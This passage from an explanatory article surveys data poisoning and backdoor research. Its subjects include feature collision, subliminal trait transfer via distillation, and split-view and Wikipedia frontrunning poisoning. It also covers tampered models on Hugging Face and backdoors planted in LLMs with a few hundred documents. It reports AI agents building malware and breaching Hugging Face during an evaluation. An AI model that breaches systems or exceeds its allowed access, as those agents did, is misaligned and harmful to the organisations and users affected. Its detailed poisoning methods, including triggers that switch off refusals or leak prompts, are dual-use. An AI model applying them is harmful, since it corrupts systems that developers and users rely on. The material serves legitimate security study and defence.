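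A recogniser for five people identified 87.8% of these images as one of the five with more than 99% confidence. The attacker can't choose whom to impersonate, but that hardly matters if the system admits any employee. The attack is easy to spot because the largest feature in normal face photographs never exceeded about 47, while the attacker aims for 1,000. When Rezaei and Liu limited the crafted feature to 200, fewer than 1% of the images worked.

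*Headless Horseman* (2020) describes another attack that needs only the feature extractor, not knowledge of the victim's categories. The attack lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier by over 40%. All of these attacks are evasion, not poisoning, because they change neither the training data nor the parameters.

### Defences against disguised inputs

The defence that worked best for Wang and colleagues retrains every layer of the fine-tuned model, with a penalty whenever the features at layer K come too close to the pre-trained model's. For face recognition, this cut the success of targeted attacks from 92.6% to 30.9%, while accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.7%. For iris recognition, accuracy rose. Training took two hours instead of a few minutes. But attackers who would accept any wrong answer still succeeded 91.5% of the time on faces, so the merchant would gain little.

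The researchers also tried blanking random pixels, classifying the image three times and taking a majority vote. With about 40% of the pixels blanked, targeted attacks on faces succeeded 30.3% of the time and accuracy was 91.4%. On irises, blanking just 2% of the pixels cut accuracy from 88% to 52%. An attacker who expects this defence can allow for missing pixels when preparing the image. Finally, they suggested but didn't test a vote among several models built on different pre-trained ones, and they cite work in which attackers fooled a whole group of models at once.

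Rezaei and Liu concluded that retraining more layers is not an effective defence, because the parameters don't change enough. Their survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) recommends considerably changing the feature extractor, which is compatible with that finding. *Renofeation* (2020) reports that an attack designed for last-layer retraining also fooled models with every layer fine-tuned. Models trained from random starting values resisted it much better but were often much less accurate.

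### Poisoning the fine-tuning set

These attacks don't help a tile maker who has no control over the photograph that the merchant takes of a cracked tile. But if some of the maker's own photographs reach the fine-tuning set, it can try feature collision, a clean-label attack that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The attacker starts with a harmless base image b, such as an intact tile, and a target t, the cracked tile that should pass. The poison p is the image x that minimises

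‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term moves the poison's features towards the target's, and the second keeps its pixels close to the base image's. A larger β makes the image look more natural but the collision less exact. The attacker alternates between a small step that brings the features closer to the target's and a small step back towards the base image. The result still looks like an intact tile, so the merchant's staff correctly label it "intact".

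This is easiest to understand if φ produces only two features, so that each photograph is a point on a plane. Intact tiles cluster around (2, 2) and cracked tiles around (8, 2), and the classifier separates them with a vertical line halfway between. The target is an unusual cracked tile at (8, 6), above the main cluster. The poison is very close to it, at (8, 6.1), but is labelled "intact". To classify the poison as intact, training tilts the top of the line to the right until the line passes below the poison and above the cracked cluster. This puts the target on the "intact" side too, although it was never in the training set.

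Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a public network, retraining only its last layer to separate dogs from fish. They added one poisoned image to 1,800 clean ones and repeated the experiment with 1,099 different targets. The attack succeeded every time, and accuracy on other images fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The poisoned image rotated the boundary between dogs and fish by an average of 23 degrees.

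They warn that attacks don't normally succeed every time. In their experiment, the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could always find a boundary that gave the poison its assigned label. The merchant's classifier, with 4,000 photographs, would not be guaranteed to find one. In the transfer-learning benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, feature collision succeeded only 22% of the time, even when the attacker knew the network.

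### Why one image fails when every layer trains

Freezing φ keeps the poison next to the target in feature space throughout training. If the victim trains every layer, the network can fit the poison's labels more easily by changing φ than by moving the decision boundary.

Shafahi and colleagues showed this with a small network trained on CIFAR-10, using a frog as the base and an aeroplane as the target. Before retraining, the poisoned frog had almost the same features as the aeroplane. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poisoned frog's features were close to those of other frogs again, while the aeroplane's features stayed the same and the decision boundary hardly moved. The poisoned frog had matched the aeroplane because of small flaws in the early layers, and training on the poison with its correct label fixed them.

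To stop the network from separating the target from the poisoned images, the attacker can blend a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimising it, much as Chen and colleagues blended in their triggers. With the copy at 30% strength and 50 poisoned images made from different bases, the attack made the network mistake a chosen bird for a dog about 60% of the time. The boundary stayed in place and the target's features moved, because the network couldn't find features that separated the bird from all 50 poisoned dogs. The attack worked better on atypical targets. When the aim was to have aeroplanes classified as frogs, it succeeded for 53% of random targets and 70% of those the network was least sure about.

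These results are fairly weak evidence about larger systems, because the network's clean accuracy was only 74.5% and it started from parameters already trained for the task. The target is also sometimes visible when blended in at 30%. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) extended clean-label poisoning to attackers who don't know the victim's network. *MetaPoison* (2020) claimed the first clean-label success against deep networks trained from scratch, but it replaced feature collision with an approximation of the two-level problem, as gradient matching later did.

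### Traits that pass through generated data

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. This practice is called distillation. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. It has four steps:

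1. The researchers instruct a language model to love a particular animal, such as the panda. This is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of random numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything else, and keep 10,000.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on those numbers, without the instruction.
4. They ask this student to name its favourite animal, and compare it with a student trained on numbers from a model that had no instruction.

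The student named the teacher's animal more often in many cases, though not all. The effect was stronger for politicians than for animals. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher that had been told to favour him. A simple classifier could barely distinguish number sequences from a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.5.

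Cloud and colleagues also reported that misaligned behaviour (harmful conduct the developer didn't intend) could spread this way, and that code and written reasoning could carry traits as well. Suppose the merchant fine-tunes a public chatbot on sample answers from a contractor. The contractor could instruct a copy of the same chatbot to prefer one tile maker, use it to generate the answers, and then remove every mention of that maker. Nobody has shown that this exact scheme works, but reading the answers would probably not reveal it.

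### Why the two models must share a base

In the original experiments, traits passed reliably only when teacher and student started from the same pre-trained model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for this. Suppose both start with parameters θ₀ and the trait has moved the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of slopes that shows how much each output changes with each parameter at θ₀. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly JΔ. One step of gradient descent towards those outputs changes the student's parameters by

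Δ_S = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. To check whether this takes the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · Δ_S = η‖JΔ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher's change. It leads partly towards that change unless the outputs contain no trace of it. This holds even if the data never mentions pandas. If the student started from different parameters, its slopes would differ from the teacher's, the right-hand side would no longer be a square, and the step could lead either towards the teacher's change or away from it.

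*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) both point out that this argument guarantees only the first step, near the shared starting point. It also does not fully fit the number experiment, because a teacher that gets its preference from an instruction has not changed its parameters.

### How reliable is the effect?

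Replications in 2026 found that the effect is real but unreliable. In experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, it was strong in Qwen, weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral 8B. For some animals, training on numbers from a teacher that preferred the animal even made the student model choose it less often. Chess moves transmitted traits less well than numbers. After the animal training, Qwen gave a proper one-word answer only about half the time, down from 99%, which a developer would probably notice. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in one of four models, and none for complex opinions such as a belief that AI is superior to humans.

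Transfer depends heavily on the method of fine-tuning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the size of the LoRA adapter, which most of these experiments train in place of the whole model. Transfer was strongest at intermediate sizes and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of the input. A student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the instructions were the same in training and testing, but reached only 12.9% when they were left out in testing.

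Subliminal learning may be more than an artifact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that the effect is typically absent when the student trains all its parameters freely. But they restored it without LoRA by adding penalties that restrict how far the model adapts, and more training data made it stronger. Many developers use LoRA because it costs less than full fine-tuning, so an attacker wouldn't need unusual conditions.

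A shared base may not be necessary for every kind of data. Numbers carried traits poorly between different models, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an experiment in which ordinary language carried a trait across architectures. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a modified attack that works whichever models the attacker and the victim use, and that survived all 11 of the data-level defences tested.

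## How do poisoned data and tampered models reach the people who train?

Most of the experiments described so far gave the attacker a share of the training data or let the attacker supply the model. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that hundreds of papers make this assumption, and ask how an attacker would get poisoned data into a training set. Some routes are still only theoretical. Researchers have demonstrated others in harmless experiments, and a few have already brought poisoned data or models, or something close to them, into real systems.

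### Buying expired domains

Maintainers of large image datasets usually publish an index of web addresses and captions rather than the images themselves, because storage is expensive and republishing other people's pictures carries copyright and privacy risks. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 408 million of them. The maintainer fetched each image once, possibly years ago, but whoever controls the address today decides what the next downloader receives. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for attacks that replace the original images in this way.

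The simplest way to gain control of an address is to buy it. Website owners lease their domain names and sometimes stop paying, after which anyone can take over the lease. In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked those by the number of images per dollar. The table shows five of the datasets, and the figures in the last two columns are minimums.

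| Dataset | Released | Images listed (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

The paper is slightly inconsistent about how much of each dataset $1,000 could buy. The text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79%, while the full table, which refers to 2023, gives 0.01% to 0.61%. The attack is cheap on either set of figures. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images.

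Even a new dataset is exposed. On the day COYO-700M was released, 30 August 2022, $1,000 would have bought lapsed domains hosting 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

Buying domains that host a dataset's images works as an attack only if people download the dataset after the purchase. To find out whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year, answering every request for an image with "not found". They counted a download only if a single network address asked for at least 90% of the images they controlled in a dataset and at least half of its requests to their domains were for that dataset. Even by this strict test, they recorded more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

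The attacker can replace images but not captions, which are fixed in the index. Carlini and colleagues therefore chose entries whose captions already suited the attack. To make a model classify an unrelated picture as an apple, they found 1,000 entries with "apple" in the caption on domains an attacker could buy, and replaced the images with that picture in their own copy of LAION-400M. They then trained an open version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the whole dataset. The attack worked for six of the ten pictures they tried, with about 0.00025% of the data poisoned for each. A similar attack, meant to make a safety filter flag harmless pictures as indecent, worked for nine out of ten. These success rates are rough because training was so expensive that they tested all 20 attacks in a single run.

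They also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In CC-3M, they searched for domains that had changed both their owner and their images. They found one, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M either. The search of CC-3M covered only domains with more than ten images, so it could have missed a small attack. On this evidence, researchers have demonstrated split-view poisoning, but nobody is known to have used it in an attack.

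### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site and instead publishes complete snapshots, which many developers use as training text. It takes snapshots of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers quickly undo most vandalism (about half of it within five minutes), but a bad edit that is live when the copying program reaches the page stays in that snapshot permanently. An attacker who knew when the program would reach a page could edit it just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

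The timing turns out to be fairly predictable. Copying English Wikipedia takes nearly a day, and several programs work through the articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady pace. With t₀ for the start of the snapshot, tᵢ for the moment it reaches article i, and a prime for the previous snapshot,

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ′ − t₀′)

Suppose the last snapshot started at midnight and reached the article on ceramic tiles at 09:20. If the next one starts at 00:30, it should reach that article at about 09:50. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes the start times, and the attacker can use the public edit history to estimate when the last snapshot reached the article.

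Most of these predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. To allow for further uncertainty about the true times, Carlini and colleagues assumed that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the snapshot. About 32% of reversions take longer than that. By combining the snapshot timing and reversion times for each article, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Of 35 other languages, 22 were easier to attack than English, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%, mainly because smaller editions take less time to copy and so have more predictable schedules.

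This is weaker evidence than the domain study provides. The researchers calculated everything from past edits and, for ethical reasons, made none of their own. They concede that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. But they also assumed only one attempt per article, and an attacker targeting a single article could keep trying.

Carlini and colleagues suggested two remedies. Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Since editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, this would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles from an attack timed to the snapshot. It could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, which would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither would stop an edit so subtle that no editor objected to it. Researchers at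 Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

### What hashes protect, and what they miss

Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of every image. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. The maintainer calculates the hash from the image as collected and publishes it in the index. The downloader calculates the hash of the image they receive and discards the image if the two hashes differ.

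The check stops anyone who buys the domain later, but it also throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. Website owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded the rest. Perceptual hashes tolerate such small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash.

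A matching hash shows only that the image has not changed since the maintainer calculated the hash. If the attacker controlled the page when the maintainer collected the image, the maintainer will have hashed the poisoned image, and every downloader's check will succeed. The same problem arises if a maintainer adds hashes years after the release by downloading everything again. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training text, is even harder to protect because there is no earlier trusted copy to compare it with.

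After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B published hashes. The researchers also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional too, because many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, already had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

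Reviewers for the conference that published the paper in 2024 objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing, and so reveals no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection, and that three more datasets had appeared without hashes since they first released the paper.

### Commenting on other people's websites

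An attacker doesn't have to own a page to put text on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined comment sections, where a program can post the same claim on thousands of sites. They estimated the chance that an attempt on a random page would end up in a language model's training data as

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

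Researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. When they replaced the real comments in the stored pages with poisoned ones, 71.9% of the poisoned comments remained after a standard program extracted the text. Of the pages where they remained, 5.5% passed a published set of filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three percentages gives 0.13%, the estimated share of all pages on which a poisoned comment would survive both extraction and filtering.

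Other researchers have planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents, a result the next section examines. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place that many. Most attempts would fail because the page had no comment section. An attacker who could identify pages that have comment sections and that crawlers visit would need only about 6,300 successful comments, by the same calculation.

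The true number is probably higher. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on test websites on their own machines, with default settings that allow anonymous posting, so they could not see what spam filters and moderators on real sites would have removed. The route has therefore been demonstrated only in simulation. They also used the method to rule out online advertisements, which had practically no chance of inclusion because their text isn't on the page when crawlers like Common Crawl's save it.

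To test whether such comments would affect a model, Graf and colleagues trained small language models on text that included praise for one car maker over a rival. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the praised company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning (further training on examples of requests and good answers), the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so the attack would have little effect on a finished chatbot.

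### Publishing propaganda in bulk

Someone with enough money can publish millions of pages on their own sites instead of relying on other people's. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites in dozens of languages, is the best-known suspected case. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. NewsGuard cited an estimate that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and argued that they were aimed at AI systems rather than people.

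Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this reading later in 2025 in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In their own test of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and about 8% referred to Pravda sites. They attributed this mostly to gaps in the available information. A chatbot that searches the web may find only Pravda's version of an obscure claim that no reliable outlet has covered.

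Much of the disagreement probably arises because NewsGuard asked specifically about claims that the network had spread. But neither study shows that anyone poisoned a model, because a chatbot that looks up a Pravda article while answering a question can repeat its claims even if its training data contained none of them. The mass publication has been observed, but its effect on trained models is still disputed.

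### Artists and protesters

Other people poison data openly, as a protest. Nightshade, a tool that academic researchers released in January 2024, lets artists make barely visible changes to an image so that a model trained on it associates the caption with the wrong subject. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people downloaded the tool 250,000 times within five days, and that fewer than 100 altered images can corrupt a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. The paper also cites work showing that protections of this kind weaken when developers adapt their training or enlarge the images first. The download count doesn't show how many altered images reached a training set or whether they damaged any commercial model.

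Zhang and colleagues studied 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities to find out what opponents of AI do. In the communities devoted to the dispute over AI, data poisoning made up only 4.6% of the actions people discussed or reported. Altering images with tools like Nightshade, which the researchers counted separately, was much more common.

The newer campaigns target text and code. Poison Fountain, a service that appeared in December 2025, generates faulty documents on request, and participating website owners redirect AI crawlers to it. In 2026, researchers checked 322 of its documents by hand and found at least one defect, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 68% of them. Nepenthes, from January 2025, is a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. It is mainly meant to waste crawlers' time, but the nonsense on those pages can also end up in training data.

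Zhang and colleagues found 564 different documents from three such sites in Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit and only 14 from Poison Fountain. All three sites belong to the people who built the tools. The researchers also checked five other sites where people had reported using tools of this kind, including one independent copy of Poison Fountain, and found nothing from them in the archives.

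Zhang and colleagues then searched part of FineWeb, a public collection of training text drawn from Common Crawl, and found one page from the Nepenthes maze among more than 443 million documents. This act of protest is the clearest observed case of deliberately bad text reaching a published training set, though on a tiny scale. They didn't train any models on this text, so they can't tell whether it does any harm.

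Poison Fountain's code may need a different route into training sets, because developers usually collect code from public repositories rather than web pages. At least one tool packages poisoned code as a software project and uploads it to GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much of this code reaches training sets.

### Labellers, users and volunteers

Developers get training data from strangers when they scrape it, but also when they hire outside firms to label examples, retrain models on what users do, or accept example conversations from volunteers.

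A dishonest employee at a labelling firm could plant a backdoor with false labels, but Vassilev and colleagues include no such case in their list of real poisoning attacks. For now, concern about labellers is based on argument and on experiments in which researchers falsified the labels themselves.

All the cases on that list involve models that kept learning from outsiders after release:

- In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.
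- Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail in several large campaigns, hoping to shift its spam filter so that later malicious emails would get through. Vassilev and colleagues date these loosely to about the same time as Tay, and don't say how well they worked.
- Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one family of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for money) through a virus-sharing platform, so that VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, would misclassify that family. MITRE's ATLAS dates the case to 2020.

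The Gmail campaigns aimed to get spam through the filter, whereas the dictionary attack on SpamBayes caused legitimate mail to be filtered out. Both exploited the same weakness, which was that anyone who could send an email could also supply a training example.

None of these attackers had special access, and $60 would have been enough for the domain attack. Vassilev and colleagues therefore seem too reassuring when they say that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process.

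Donated examples carry a similar risk. Chatbot developers use collections of model answers and of human preferences between answers, and some of these collections accept outside contributions. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoned examples changed models during instruction tuning, and others in which poisoned preference data gave a model a backdoor that switched off its refusals. Vassilev and colleagues list no real case of an attack by this route.

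### Tampered models on sharing sites

A harmful download can contain malicious code, altered weights (another word for parameters) or both, and the evidence for each is different.

PoisonGPT, from July 2023, is the standard demonstration of altered weights. Mithril Security, a French company, edited the parameters of GPT-J-6B, a public language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited model answered other questions as before and scored within about 0.1 percentage points of the original on a common benchmark. The company then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models and datasets, under a name that left one letter out of "EleutherAI".

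PoisonGPT was strictly a case of model poisoning with a single target, not a backdoor, because the wrong answer needed no trigger. Mithril did not show that anyone had built a product on the model, and it had a commercial interest in the demonstration because it was developing a tool to certify where models come from. Still, the demonstration required only an account and a plausible name, without a break-in or access to training data.

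Malicious code in models now appears outside demonstrations. Python's pickle, an older file format for models, can include instructions that the computer runs as it opens the file. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that used pickle files to give an outsider control of the victim's machine. The site's scanner had not flagged either model.

In November 2026, a new account published what looked like an adapted version of Meta's Llama model, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog. The files contained no weights, but they did contain a program for stealing passwords and keys. The program would run on the computer of anyone who loaded the model and allowed it to execute its bundled code.

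Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had made it and posted that machine's secrets online. The secrets showed that the author was an AI agent. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second fake model, which the site did not flag. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

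As far as the published accounts show, neither case involved a backdoor in the weights. This fits with how MITRE grades the evidence, rating it higher for malware than for poisoned weights. But people eventually notice stolen passwords, while a good backdoor gives them no reason to look for it, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety for weights than it would be for malware.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

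An attacker who broke into a sharing site could replace a trusted model without a misspelt name. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the agents reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intrusion had occurred during an evaluation of its own models.

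AI agents breached Hugging Face with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the site's processing software to run code on its machines. The harm came from code attached to the data, and a model trained on the examples would not have been the target. Hugging Face reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications it hosts for users. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated this statement without adding evidence. The incident therefore doesn't count as a known case of poisoning.

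The company said it had verified that its own software packages were clean, but for the hosted models and datasets it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. It said this within days of the intrusion, while it was still working out whether the agents had reached customers' data. The merchant's engineer could check whether one model had been tampered with without relying on the company, but only by comparing the hash of a fresh download with one recorded before July.

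## How many poisoned documents does a language model need?

Experiments published since October 2025 suggest that the number of poisoned documents in a language model's training data matters more than their share, at least for simple behaviours. Researchers used to measure the poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker needed a fixed percentage, large models would be fairly safe, because a developer who collected ten times as much text would force the attacker to supply ten times as much poison.

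### Poisoning a fixed share

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained language models from scratch, with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters. Each model read 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), of which 0.1% were poisoned. The researchers then turned the models into chatbots with clean alignment training, first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. They tried four attacks, each on separate models:

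- Denial of service: a trigger makes the model produce gibberish.
- Context extraction: a trigger makes the model repeat its prompt, which may contain private instructions.
- Jailbreaking: a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests.
- Belief manipulation: the model favours one product over another, or repeats a false fact, without any trigger.

Every attack except jailbreaking survived alignment training. The denial-of-service trigger produced gibberish in up to 100% of replies. In models with more than a billion parameters, context extraction leaked more of the prompt than a hand-written attack on a clean model. The jailbreaking trigger did not make the models measurably less safe, although their replies often became incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to learn coherent harmful answers, so a more capable model might be less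 safe. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* did survive safety training, but Hubinger and colleagues planted them after pre-training, with a large amount of malicious data.

Zhang and colleagues then lowered the share of poisoned training data for denial of service, their strongest attack. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and still clearly worked at 0.001%. They considered even 0.1% realistic because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of one public training set. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would poison just under 0.3% of that set.

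Every model in this experiment was trained on the same amount of text, so 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. The results therefore can't show whether the attacks depended on the percentage of poisoned tokens or on their number.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by giving larger models more text but the same number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the best ratio for a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data, and did three training runs for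 each number, making 72 models in total.

The attack was denial of service again. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then a stretch of random tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which describes how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Fluent text has a low perplexity, and random tokens have a very high one. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

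With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to supply 0.1% of the training data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
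|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in every model. By then, the largest model had been trained on about as many poisoned documents as the smallest, but on more than 20 times as much clean text.

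The two denial-of-service experiments agree fairly well if the poison is counted in tokens. In the earlier one, Zhang's team succeeded with a million tokens, a poisoning rate of 0.001%, but did not clearly succeed with 100,000, the next lower amount tested. Souly's team failed with 168,000 tokens and succeeded with 420,000. The comparison is rough because Zhang's team used shorter documents and measured the effect after alignment training, whereas Souly's team measured it before.

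### Does clean data really make no difference?

The larger models in the main experiment had more clean text to dilute the poison, but larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and double the usual text are a better test of dilution because the amount of clean text varied fourfold while model size stayed the same. The attack was about equally effective across these runs.

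Fourfold is still a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full training set for OLMo, the public model whose design they copied. The full set must have held about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per parameter for a 7-billion-parameter model, while Souly and colleagues never went above about 40 per parameter. In a training set that large, 250 of their documents would make up only 0.00002%, and their results don't show whether that would be enough.

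They did test a wider range of shares of poison, from 0.1% to 5%, with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a version saved halfway through. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Triggers that merely resembled the real one rarely made the model switch language.

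The distribution of poisoned examples across batches mattered a little. A model trains on examples in batches and takes one step of gradient descent per batch. When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect the attack succeeds only after the model has taken a certain number of steps on poisoned data, and 50 poisoned examples in one batch produce only one step. An attacker who scattered documents across the web would rarely have this problem.

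Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued training for at least 1,700 steps after the attack's success rate had reached almost 100%, and the rate fell by different amounts depending on how they had mixed in the poison. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which one makes the backdoor last longest. A developer therefore can't tell from these results how much clean training would be enough to remove it.

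### Small numbers in fine-tuning

Attacks on fine-tuning had already worked with few poisoned examples. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, 2023) poisoned collections of requests and answers so that a chosen phrase made the model misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. About 100 poisoned examples were enough, and the model's ordinary accuracy did not change.

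Rando and Tramèr poisoned preference data, in which people record which of two answers they prefer, so that a trigger switched off a chatbot's refusals. Developers use such data to train a separate reward model that predicts people's choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The attack works only if the poison's effect survives both stages of training. Souly and colleagues note that studies of this kind often reported only what share of the data was poisoned, and that none examined how success changed with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

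They therefore varied the mix of clean and poisoned data themselves, using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They taught the models to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success on the Llama model, which again depended on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

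Carlini and colleagues showed in an experiment with CLIP that image-text models can also learn from very little poisoned data. But they trained a single model on a single dataset, so their result doesn't show whether a larger dataset would have required more.

### More complicated behaviour

Davies and Gal (2025), two of Souly's co-authors, announced that 250 documents could create a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". That claim is too broad, because the experiment tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limited the claim to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* similarly notes that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data and that the largest models are much bigger than any in the experiment.

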